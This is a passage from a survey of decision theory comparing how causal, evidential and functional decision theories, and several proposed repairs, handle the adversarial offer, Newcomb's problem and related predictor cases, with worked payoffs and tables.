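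Choosing a whole plan can also leave an agent worse off. Schwarz considers Newcomb Insurance, where the agent picks boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. One plan is to choose the boxes at random and bet that she was wrong. Another is to take one box and bet that she was right. If the opaque box holds $100, both plans pay $125 on average. If it is empty, the random plan averages $25 and the one-box plan loses $75. So the random plan looks at least as good either way. But people who take one box usually find the $100. Against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, people who follow the one-box plan average $105, while people who randomise average $75 if she is equally likely to predict either choice. An agent that chooses a whole plan can get more from the boxes it faces, but those boxes are then likely to hold less.

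### Judging each box by its worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that the buyer shouldn't settle on a single set of odds for the seller's prediction. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, defends a similar view of the Frustrater and thinks it applies to the adversarial offer too. Borchert borrows an example from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon. A box contains coloured balls, some with red spots. Exactly three of the balls are blue, and one of those three has a spot. If you draw a blue ball, the chance that it has a spot is one third. But you have no basis for putting a figure on the chance of drawing a spotted ball, because you don't know what else is in the box. Similarly, the buyer knows how likely a box is to hold money if he buys it, but perhaps not how likely it is to hold money overall.

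Suppose he therefore considers several probability distributions. Under one, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted B1, and under another, a 75% chance that she predicted B2. He values each option by the distribution that is worst for it:

- Buying B1: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, using the first distribution.
- Buying B2: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, using the second.
- Declining: $0 under either.

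He declines. Since he expects to decline on Tuesday, he also has no reason to pay on Monday.

An agent who compares options by their worst-case expected payoff still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If he thinks the chance of the million could be anything from 10% to 90%, the worst case is $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every probability in that range, so its worst case is also $1,000 better. The same reasoning applies whenever one option causally dominates another.

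The proof that CDT always recommends buying doesn't carry over to the worst-case rule. Under each distribution, at least one box has a 50% chance or better of holding money, but which box it is varies, and the rule uses a different distribution for each box. The causalist may feel that the buyer should buy anyway, since some box beats declining whichever distribution is right. Borchert answers with a simple choice. Option A pays $10 for certain, B pays $11 in one state and nothing in the other, and C does the reverse. In each state, B or C beats A, but A is still the sensible choice for anyone who isn't confident about the state.

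The refusal depends mainly on the worst-case rule. Isaac Levi, who pioneered the use of sets of probabilities, proposed that an option is permissible only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Declining is not best under any of them, so a buyer who follows Levi's rule would still buy a box.

The worst-case rule also gives the buyer a reason to toss a coin, which ordinary CDT never does. If the seller can't predict the coin, tossing it to choose a box is worth about $0.69 under either distribution, so he would prefer it to declining. If she empties the boxes when she sees a toss, he declines. The rule gives the man in Dicing with Death the same reason to use a coin, and he would pay up to 4.9 units for the merchant's.

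The two boxes are roughly what philosophers call complementary bets, because whenever one loses, the other wins. Many hold that a rational agent should accept at least one of such a pair if the odds are this good. The worst-case buyer refuses both, even when no one is trying to outwit him. Suppose he can buy one $1 ticket, on either red or black, that pays $3 if a ball drawn from an urn is that colour. If he knows only that between 25% and 75% of the balls are red, he refuses both tickets. Seamus Bradley, a philosopher who works on imprecise probabilities, argues that agents with such beliefs needn't accept either bet.

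Another problem Borchert mentions is that the worst-case rule can lead agents to refuse free information. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin out of sight, and the agent will be able to buy a ticket for $1 that pays $3 if it landed heads, for an expected profit of $0.50. Before he decides, someone draws a ball from the same urn and offers to say whether the coin and ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, heads is exactly as likely as red was, and if they don't, heads is as likely as black was. Either probability could be as low as 25%, so he would refuse the ticket whichever answer he heard. He would therefore pay up to $0.50 not to hear it, although he could have listened and bought the ticket anyway, which is uncomfortably like paying to avoid Tuesday's sale.

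### Can the buyer stay so uncertain?

The repair also works only if the buyer ignores what he knows about himself. A buyer who knows he follows the worst-case rule knows he will decline. If he takes this into account, he thinks each box is 87.5% likely to hold $3, as any buyer who is sure of declining does, and he wants to buy.

Borchert argues that agents shouldn't reason this way, because the fact that you will probably do something is no reason for or against doing it. In Borchert's example, a predictor has put $100 in a black box if she foresaw that you would choose black, or $10 in a silver box if she foresaw silver. You have a slight compulsion to pick shiny things, though doing so makes you a little sad. If you are 95% sure you will pick silver and you trust the predictor completely, CDT values silver at $9.50 and black at $5. It seems wrong that a compulsion you dislike should justify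 taking the silver box.

That is a reasonable complaint, but the buyer can get the same probability without predicting his own choice. Suppose he has declined a thousand times and the seller has let him look inside the boxes each time. He will have found money in each box about 875 times. He then seems to have little reason to take seriously a distribution on which B1 is probably empty. Yet if he relies on his record and buys B1, it will probably be empty. Borchert could reply that the buyer should not base a choice on a probability that changes as soon as he acts on it, but that brings back the question of stability, which the set of probabilities was meant to avoid.

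### Making the buyer averse to risk

Solomon thinks that safe options like the $40 envelope are appealing because of risk aversion, and that CDT can accommodate this. The proposal uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus a weighted sum of the improvements from each outcome to the next better one. The weight on each improvement is a function r of the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Solomon uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain gains. For example, a 50% chance of an extra $100 adds $25 to an option's value instead of $50.

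In the Frustrater, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that he predicted the envelope and a 25% chance that he predicted each box. A given box is then 75% likely to hold at least $50 and 25% likely to hold $100, so it is worth

0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25.

The envelope is worth $40, so the agent takes it. Without the aversion to risk, each box would be worth $50. In Newcomb's problem the agent still takes both boxes, since doing so adds $1,000 to every outcome.

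The adversarial offer is less kind to this repair. If P is the buyer's probability that a box holds $3, buying it is worth 3P² − 1 dollars. With the seller 75% accurate and her mistakes evenly split, this gives:

| If the buyer is | Chance that B1 holds $3 | B1 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| equally likely to buy either box, and sure to buy one | 56.25% | −$0.05 |
| sure he will buy B1 | 25% | −$0.81 |
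| sure he will decline | 87.5% | $1.30 |

A buyer who is evenly split between the boxes narrowly prefers to decline. But as he becomes more confident that he will decline, the boxes look better. His deliberation settles when he is about 48% likely to buy each box and 5% likely to decline, where all three options are worth $0. Solomon's agent in the Frustrater does better, ending up about 85% likely to take the envelope if the predictor is 90% accurate.

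A more cautious buyer could settle on declining only if he would refuse to pay $1 for an 87.5% chance of $3. He would then also refuse those terms in an honest lottery, and few people would accept being that cautious just to resist an unusual seller.

The seller can also easily respond by raising the prize. At $3.50 she still makes $0.125 per sale on average, while a buyer who is evenly split values each box at about $0.11 more than its price and buys. If her accuracy is above 75%, she can find a profitable prize that tempts him whatever he believes. He always thinks at least one box is 50% or more likely to hold the prize. Squaring that probability gives a weight of at least 0.25, so any prize above $4 makes the box worth more to him than its $1 price. With 90% accuracy and a $5 prize, she makes $0.50 per sale on average. This degree of risk aversion raises the accuracy she needs to be sure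 of a profitable sale from just over 50% to just over 75%.

Risk aversion increases the amount a buyer would pay on Monday to avoid the sale. If he expects to buy a box, he expects a 25% chance of gaining $2 and a 75% chance of losing $1, which he values at 3 × 0.25² − 1, or about −$0.81. He would therefore pay up to about $0.81 to avoid the sale, more than three times what an ordinary CDT buyer would pay.

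In Two Rooms, Solomon's risk-averse agent prefers Room 2 to a certain $35 if it is sure it will take the envelope. But if it is only 85% likely to take the envelope, it has about a 13% chance of leaving with nothing. Room 2 is then worth only about $30 on Solomon's formula, so the agent would choose Room 1.

Solomon doesn't insist that risk aversion is rational. A causalist who thinks it irrational can say that we make the same familiar mistake when we prefer the envelope. This explanation doesn't fit the adversarial offer well, because even someone who cares only about average winnings has a reason to refuse it. Solomon would answer, as causalists usually do, that such averages rely on evidential probabilities.

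### Using only values that can guide the choice

Spencer and Wells propose, more radically, that an agent should maximise causal expected utility only if it has *stable access* to it. An agent has stable access if there is some option that it can know to be best by that measure, and could still know to be best after taking into account that it will choose it. Otherwise the measure can't guide the agent, because the agent could never know both what it will do and that this is the best thing to do.

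A two-boxer has stable access in Newcomb's problem, but the buyer in the adversarial offer lacks it because none of his options is ratifiable. Without stable access, causal expected utility is irrelevant to what he should do, so the proof that some box is worth at least $0.50 no longer gives him a reason to buy it.

This differs from a rule that always favours ratifiable options. Spencer and Wells discuss a case by Skyrms with three shells, J, K and L. If a reliable predictor predicted J, then J holds $1 and the others are empty. If she predicted K, then K holds $9 and L holds $10. If she predicted L, those two amounts are swapped. J is empty in both cases. J is the only ratifiable option, but Spencer and Wells think it absurd to require people to take J for a dollar when they don't expect to choose it.

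The proposal still needs something else to guide the buyer. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, suggests a series of measures running from CDT's to EDT's. CDT's measure holds fixed the whole past that the agent can't influence. Each later measure leaves out a little more of the most recent history, until nothing is held fixed and the measure is the same as EDT's. The agent uses the first measure in the series that gives it a stable choice.

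For the buyer, any measure that holds the seller's prediction fixed is unstable. Once the measure goes back far enough that it no longer holds the prediction fixed, buying either box is worth −$0.25 and declining is worth $0, and these values stay the same when he becomes sure he will decline. He therefore declines on Tuesday and, expecting this, pays nothing on Monday. In Newcomb's problem the first measure is already stable, so he takes both boxes.

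This repair handles the three tests best, but it doesn't keep causal dominance as a general rule. In Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrater, an agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. One button pays $100 and the other nothing, and using the right hand adds $5. The predictor puts the money behind the button she expects the agent not to press. She is 90% accurate about right-handed presses but only 50% accurate about left-handed ones. Pressing with the right hand is always $5 better than pressing the same button with the left. But right-handed presses average 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15, and left-handed ones average $50. Spencer and Wells say the agent should use its left hand.

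They keep a weaker principle, that an agent who knows that one option causally dominates all the others should choose it. This is enough for two-boxing, but it has the odd consequence that removing an option the agent may never have wanted can change which hand it should use. If someone disconnects the black button, pressing the white one with the right hand dominates the only remaining alternative, so the agent should switch hands.

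Borchert and Spencer later devised a case that counts against Spencer's series of measures. They begin with an agent who can take an envelope containing at least $40 for free or pay $20 for it. A predictor has added $40 to the envelope if she foresaw that the agent would pay. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and Spencer's theory says not to pay. They then add two boxes that together hold $200, with a second predictor who leaves empty whichever box she expects the agent to take. If the first predictor foresaw payment, each box gets an extra $40.

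With the new boxes added, no measure that holds the boxes' contents fixed gives a stable choice. The theory has to use one that leaves out both predictions, and under that measure the agent should pay $20 for an envelope it could have had for free. Adding the new boxes turns the agent from a two-boxer into something like a one-boxer, even though it takes neither of them. Borchert and Spencer conclude that combining two-boxing with taking the safe option is harder than people had realised.

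The table compares the repairs, assuming a $3 prize and a seller who is 75% accurate.

| Repair | Adversarial offer | Opt-out version | Newcomb's problem | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chosen after the prediction | Buys, losing $0.25 on average | Doesn't pay, then buys | Takes both boxes | Leaves the original loss in place |
| Policy chosen before the prediction | Declines | Doesn't pay, then declines | Takes one box | Gives up two-boxing |
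| Worst case over a set of probabilities | Declines, if he ignores what he expects to do | Doesn't pay, then declines | Takes both boxes | Refuses good bets and free information |
| Risk aversion with r(p) = p² | Declines if evenly split between the boxes, but can't settle on it | Pays up to $0.81 if he expects to buy | Takes both boxes | Fails against larger prizes |
| Stable access, with Spencer's series of measures | Declines | Doesn't pay, then declines | Takes both boxes | Sometimes recommends causally dominated options |

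## How does functional decision theory refuse the offer?

Unlike the amended versions of CDT, functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it refuses the adversarial offer for the same reason. Under FDT, an agent comparing choices shouldn't hold a prediction fixed if the predictor studied how the agent makes decisions.

### What FDT varies and what it holds fixed

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly does too, because both results depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive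 dependence. Correlations can also exist without it, as when both calculators happen to be pink.

Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT can use CDT's formula, which weights each K by its unconditional probability. CDT's K describes everything that is not causally downstream of the act, whereas FDT's K describes everything that is not downstream of the output of the agent's decision procedure. The seller in the adversarial offer made her prediction before the buyer acted, so CDT includes the prediction in K and gives it the same probability whatever he does. If she made it by studying his decision procedure, it is downstream of the procedure's output, so FDT leaves it out of K and lets it vary with the choice he is considering. FDT's K still contains everything else he can't influence, such as whether she makes a mistake.

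Yudkowsky and Soares express the difference between CDT and FDT using the do operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It applies to a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. The operation do(X = x) sets X to x, recalculates every variable that can be reached from X by following the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT picks the act a with the highest expected utility under do(act = a). FDT picks the act a with the highest expected utility under do(output = a), using a graph in which arrows run from the output of the agent's decision procedure to both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast.

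An FDT agent also asks what its procedure should output in response to an observation, rather than updating on the observation. This makes no difference to a buyer facing two closed boxes, but it can cost FDT agents money in other problems.

### What FDT recommends in the schemes against CDT

A seller might run a copy of the buyer's program and predict its output unless both her coins land tails. The coins don't depend on the program's output, so FDT holds their probabilities fixed and lets her prediction vary with that output.

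| Her coins | Probability | Program buys B1 | Program buys B2 | Program buys neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one head, so she is right | 75% | −$1 | −$1 | $0 |
| Two tails, so she is wrong | 25% | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Average | | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |

FDT therefore declines. The proof that CDT must value some box at $0.50 or more doesn't apply to FDT, because the proof uses a single set of probabilities for the seller's prediction, while FDT uses a different set for each choice. B1 is 25% likely to hold money if the program buys B1, and B2 is 25% likely to hold money if the program buys B2. These two probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

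An FDT buyer who is sure he will decline believes that each box is 87.5% likely to hold $3. That belief would make a CDT buyer want to buy, but the FDT buyer still declines. When he imagines buying B1, he imagines his procedure giving a different output, which the seller's copy would also have given. He values buying either box at −$0.25 and declining at $0 however sure he becomes of his choice, so his preference for declining doesn't change.

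In the opt-out version, an agent who follows functional decision theory expects on Monday that he will decline the offer on Tuesday. Paying to opt out is therefore worth −$0.20 and not paying is worth $0, so he doesn't pay.

The third case is Spencer's variant of Newcomb Insurance, where the agent takes one box or both and then bets on whether the predictor was right. If the predictor is 90% accurate, FDT recommends taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which is worth $55 on average. An FDT agent who works backwards from the bet reaches the same plan. The agent turns down a guaranteed $25 and loses $125 one time in ten, but on average does far better than the CDT agent, who loses $15 for certain.

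EDT gives the same figures as FDT in all three cases. When the agent's procedure is the only link between the choice and the prediction, the probabilities for what is in the boxes are the same whether we learn that the agent chose B1 or suppose that its procedure output B1. These schemes are therefore a reason to abandon CDT, but not to prefer FDT to EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an old example, the smoking lesion, to distinguish FDT from EDT. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. EDT, as usually stated, recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on the act or on the output of anyone's decision procedure. FDT can therefore recommend smoking here while still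 recommending one box in Newcomb's problem.

Functional decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem, even though both problems involve a correlation that the act doesn't cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it, but would see no point in binding itself not to smoke, however early it could do so. So even by CDT's standards, a predictor differs from a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares also call the lesion problem badly confused, because it needs agents who don't know their own desires. The distinction still matters for the adversarial offer, because some sellers might work more like a lesion than like a copy of the agent.

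### A seller who goes by handwriting

Suppose the seller knows nothing about how her customers think. She has noticed that customers whose handwriting slants one way buy B1 75% of the time and B2 otherwise, while those whose handwriting slants the other way do the reverse. The two groups are the same size. She uses each customer's handwriting to predict which box he will buy, then puts $3 in the other box and leaves the predicted one empty. Her predictions are correct for 75% of the purchases of each box. The buyer knows all this except which slant goes with which box.

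His handwriting would have been the same if his procedure had chosen differently, so it seems the prediction would have been too. If so, the prediction goes back in K under FDT. He has no idea which box is empty, so he values each at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, as he would under CDT, and FDT recommends buying. But if he is like her other customers, the box he picks is only 25% likely to hold money, and he loses $0.25 on average, the same loss as under CDT. EDT still recommends declining, because it uses the 25% probability.

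The philosopher Will MacAskill objects to discontinuities of this sort between kinds of predictor. Suppose the seller's method changes in small steps, from studying the buyer's handwriting to studying his school records, then a rough sketch of how he reasons, and finally a copy of his mind with some noise added to keep her accuracy at 75%. Buyers would lose $0.25 on average at every step, yet FDT recommends buying when she uses handwriting and declining when she uses the copy.

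A defender of FDT can answer that its valuations needn't jump. Suppose the seller runs a perfect copy of the buyer with probability w and otherwise goes by handwriting. FDT then values either box at

w × (−$1) + (1 − w) × $0.50 = $0.50 − $1.50w,

which falls steadily and reaches zero when w is one third. The advice changes at that point, but any theory's advice changes somewhere as the odds get worse. What this doesn't explain is why a buyer should care where the seller's accuracy comes from if he expects to lose the same amount either way.

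### Must an accurate prediction track the procedure?

Proponents of FDT can reply that a predictor's prediction can depend on the agent's procedure even if she doesn't run it. Isaacs and Levinstein say it is enough that the procedure's output somehow influences her. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that an FDT agent can't imagine its choice differing from a sufficiently competent prediction of it, any more than it can imagine a sum having one answer this week and another the next. On this view, someone who could reliably foresee an FDT buyer's choices would almost have to be responding to how he makes them.

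The reply is somewhat stronger if we ask why handwriting should predict the choice. If every customer ran the same deterministic procedure on the same inputs, they would all buy the same box, whatever their handwriting. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the smoking lesion: in a population that all followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated. The seller's 75% figure might therefore describe customers who reason quite differently from the FDT buyer. In that case it is weak evidence about which box he will pick, the box he picks has a 50% chance of holding money, and he is right to buy.

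This doesn't cover every case, because people who follow the same theory can still differ in how they break ties or in which box they suspect is empty. If handwriting correlates with one of those differences, it can predict an FDT buyer's choice as well as anyone else's, and the buyer loses money.

Neal raises the problem for cases where the predictor goes by how earlier people in the same category chose, without modelling anyone's reasoning. If FDT therefore recommends two-boxing, it loses a major argument in its favour, that it succeeds where CDT fails. FDT might instead recommend one-boxing because the earlier participants had decision procedures too. If the agent's procedure had given a different output, theirs might have as well, and the predictor would then have different records. Neal finds this argument "rather extravagant".

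It also makes FDT's advice depend on facts about strangers. Suppose 75% of past customers in the buyer's category bought B1, so the seller predicts that he will too and leaves B1 empty. If 10% of those customers ran his decision procedure and bought B1, then had the procedure chosen B2, 65% would still have bought B1 and the seller would have made the same prediction. If 30% ran it, 55% would have bought B2 and her prediction would have changed. FDT treats the boxes' contents as fixed in the first case but not in the second, and the buyer has no obvious way to find out which case he is in.

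*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) offers a way to measure this kind of dependence. It imagines a policymaker who can decide which theory everyone follows, and compares theories by how much people would win on average. The predictor may use facts such as age, sex and education, which stay the same when the policymaker changes the theory, and may also pick up signs of the theory itself. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus that probability if everyone follows EDT. In Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and $1,000,000, CDT does better if Δ is below 0.1 percentage points, and EDT if it is above.

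Sjölander doesn't discuss FDT's verdicts, but the result covers any theory that gives everyone the same advice, provided that the predictor treats theories that give the same advice alike. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and two-boxers win more. So recommending two-boxing against such a predictor may not count against FDT.

FDT does worse on the same test in the adversarial offer, because it can't defend buying from the handwriting seller as the best policy for everyone to follow. Suppose the policymaker makes everyone follow a theory that recommends buying, and handwriting still correlates with which box they pick. The seller is still right 75% of the time, and buyers lose an average of $0.25 each. Under a theory that recommends declining, they would lose nothing. Handwriting can't affect a CDT agent's choice in Newcomb's problem, because CDT tells everyone to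 take both boxes. But in the adversarial offer, CDT may recommend either box depending on what the buyer believes, and so may FDT if it holds the boxes fixed.

Neal also thinks FDT may be unnecessary when the predictor simulates the agent in full, because CDT then recommends one-boxing too. But a deterministic CDT buyer who might be the simulated copy still can't settle on declining the adversarial offer, whereas an FDT buyer declines and has no reason to reconsider. The two theories agree if the buyer and the copy can randomise independently, since FDT then recommends choosing each of the three options with equal probability, as CDT settles on doing.

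### What if the procedure had given a different output?

Even against a seller who runs a copy of the buyer, FDT has a problem that CDT avoids. Suppose the buyer is a deterministic program whose code and inputs logically entail that it declines. To value B1 under FDT, the buyer has to consider what would happen if the same program, given the same inputs, output "buy B1", which is logically impossible. Under CDT, the buyer only has to consider what would happen if its hand picked up B1, which is logically possible.

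Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They would like an operation that takes a logical statement and revises the agent's probabilities to what they would be if the statement were true, but they don't know how to define one. So they assume someone supplies a graph showing how everything else depends on the procedure's output, and they apply Pearl's operation to that graph.

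In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that the gap is easy to fill. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If we suppose that the program outputs "buy B1", even though its code makes it decline, we could derive that B1 is empty, but also that it holds $3 or contains a round square. The buyer's probabilities also no longer obey the laws of probability, because he remains certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

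Another difficulty is that supposing FDT recommends B1 may require changing other assumptions about what it recommends. FDT declines the adversarial offer and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it is unclear whether a buyer who supposes that it recommends B1 can still assume that it recommends one-boxing. Schwarz warns that if he can't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

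Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. People can also notice when someone is predicting them and consider how their choices bear on the prediction. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, however, because a mathematician with an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, while an FDT buyer who has done the arithmetic knows that he will decline.

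### Do we need impossible suppositions?

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who buys B1 in this situation", since such agents could exist. If the buyer had been one of them when the seller examined him, she would probably have noticed and left B1 empty. Buying either box then has an expected payoff of −$0.25.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They think this leads back to the original problem. The predictor studied the function the agent actually has, so the agent would also have to imagine that everyone predicting it had made predictions to match the different function. This need not happen if the agent imagines that it already had the different function when the predictor studied it, because the predictor would then have found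 that function.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) helps to show when an ordinary supposition is enough. It adds to the usual causal graph a variable for the agent's decision rule, which determines what the agent does in each situation. CDT intervenes on the decision, and FDT intervenes on the rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule physically affects the prediction, so changing the rule changes what the predictor does through ordinary causation. The same is true of the adversarial offer if the seller inspects the buyer's program.

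A bookmaker could offer $1 tickets to two copies of a program in separate rooms, with each ticket paying only if the other copy hasn't bought the same one. MacDermott and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins to make the same point. Physically altering the rule in one copy doesn't change the other, so CDT still recommends buying. Under FDT, the agent instead considers what would happen if the code that both copies share gave a different output, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as intervening on an abstract "logical" variable. Both copies would then buy the same ticket and lose $1 each, so FDT recommends declining. FDT needs this impossible supposition here because no one examined either copy beforehand.

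Other formal work also builds the dependence into its description of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* models a predictor in Newcomb's problem who reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, she predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

Going from never one-boxing to always one-boxing raises that probability by 2α − 1, which corresponds to Sjölander's Δ. With that paper's payoffs, one-boxing is best when α is above about 55%. The calculation involves no logical falsehood, because an agent can have any value of p.

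In a different approach, programs work out the logical connections for themselves. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes programs that know each other's code and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two copies of this program play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both find the proof and cooperate. The proof depends on having the opponent's exact code, so a buyer who knows only that the seller is right three times in four can't prove what she predicted.

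The graph-based methods can handle a seller like that, but only after someone has decided which arrows to draw. If the seller has a copy of the buyer's program, the arrow from the buyer's procedure to the seller's prediction is easy to justify. If the seller predicts from handwriting or past sales, Neal and the proponents of FDT would disagree about whether to draw it. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for the other kinds of dependence that FDT relies on. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

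## Can evidential and functional decision theorists be exploited too?

Every decision theory costs its followers money in some problem, so the informative cases are what Oesterheld and Conitzer call voluntary losses, where the agent could have walked away without losing anything. EDT agents avoid such a loss in the adversarial offer, and so do FDT agents if the seller studied how the buyer decides. But EDT agents lose money to other schemes, and FDT agents sometimes pay, or let a disaster happen, even when they can see that doing so won't benefit them.

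### Paying not to look in Newcomb's box

Wells describes a variation on Newcomb's problem called Viewcomb. The agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor had forecast only whether the agent would take one box or both.

An EDT agent that looks inside the opaque box will take both boxes, because its choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents and taking both always pays $1,000 more. But the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, an agent that looks gets $101,000 on average. An agent that doesn't look will take only the opaque box and get $900,000 on average. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look.

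An EDT agent that pays $1,000 to avoid looking in the box violates a principle associated with the statistician I. J. Good, that it is always rational to gather free evidence before a decision. But the fee isn't a voluntary loss, because the agent still averages $899,000, while a CDT agent looks for free, takes both boxes and averages $101,000. The people who do best look in the box, see the million and still leave the $1,000. FDT recommends this, though Wells calls it insane.

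Isaacs and Levinstein point out that an EDT agent pays the fee to stop its later self from making a choice it now thinks is bad. A CDT buyer has the same reason for paying $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's main case, Newcomb Coin Toss, leaves EDT agents poorer than CDT agents. It reuses Wells's coin-toss box, which holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice and which the agent can take for free or needlessly buy for $3,000. After the coin has settled the contents, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay, and sets a light accordingly:

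| | She predicted that the agent would take the box for free | She predicted that the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| The box holds the cheque | Light on | On or off, by a second coin toss |
| The box holds the invoice | On or off, by a second coin toss | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the agent sees that the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, she must have predicted that, in which case the light would be on only if the box held the cheque. Paying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, she must have predicted that, in which case the light would be on whenever the box held the cheque and half the time when it held the invoice. The chance of a cheque is then two-thirds, so taking the box for free is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3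 × $4,000, or about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying.

If the light is off, an agent that pays has a one-third chance of the cheque, and an agent that takes the box for free is certain to get the invoice. EDT gives these values:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying looks $333 better whatever the light shows. (The advantage falls to roughly $200 if the predictor is 99% accurate.) But an agent that hasn't seen the light values paying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000, because the prediction has nothing to do with what is in the box. These figures are consistent because agents that pay seldom see the light on:

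- An agent that pays sees it on a quarter of the time, and averages 0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $3,667 = −$2,000.
- An agent that doesn't pay sees it on three-quarters of the time, and averages 0.75 × $2,667 − 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,000.

An EDT agent that can predict its own choices therefore expects to lose $2,000 on average if it sees the light. If it pays $2,000 not to see the light, it will take the box for free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. It pays because this is the smaller expected loss. A CDT agent knows that paying the $3,000 gains it nothing, whatever the box holds, so it looks at the light, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. FDT recommends the same, because the coin that determined the contents doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure.

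In Wells's case, the agent can't walk away, because it must take the box one way or the other. We can let it walk away for free by supposing that it already owns the box, so that if it refuses every offer, it keeps the box and all its money. An EDT agent instead pays $2,000 to have someone cover the light. Whichever way the coin landed, this leaves it $2,000 worse off than if it had refused, which is the same kind of certain loss as the CDT buyer's $0.20.

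If nobody offers to cover the light, a seller can charge the EDT agent $3,000 and give nothing in return. If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, an agent that expects to pay is certain that its box holds a $6,000 cheque. It still pays, because refusing would be a sign that the box might hold the invoice.

### How evidentialists reply to Wells

An EDT agent would do as well as a CDT agent if it could bind itself at the start to look at the light and then take the box for free. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne hold that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves here either, yet they still make money.

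Wells finds it more plausible to excuse a theory for a bad result only if no theory could avoid that result without binding. This standard doesn't excuse EDT, because CDT avoids the result. It also doesn't excuse the CDT buyer for paying on Monday, because an EDT buyer keeps his $0.20 without binding himself.

According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed objected in 2020 that the EDT and CDT agents in Wells's case aren't in equivalent situations. The EDT agent expects to follow EDT at the second stage and the CDT agent expects to follow CDT, so they face the first stage with different evidence about what will happen. Isaacs and Levinstein also see this as a weakness in the case.

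Weatherson answers that the two agents also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, where one thinks the opaque box is full and the other thinks it is empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use their greater winnings in Newcomb's problem as an argument against CDT. If Ahmed's objection works, the CDT buyer's payment on Monday doesn't count against CDT either, since he pays only because he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday. And the objection doesn't apply to the $3,000 that an EDT agent pays after seeing the light, because an EDT agent and a CDT agent could have exactly the same beliefs at that point and would still choose differently.

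Weatherson has a case of his own in which every agent has the same beliefs when the theories disagree. An agent sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that hasn't seen the coin, but has predicted the agent's strategy, then guesses how it landed. The agent's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
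| Heads, agent says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, agent says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, agent says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

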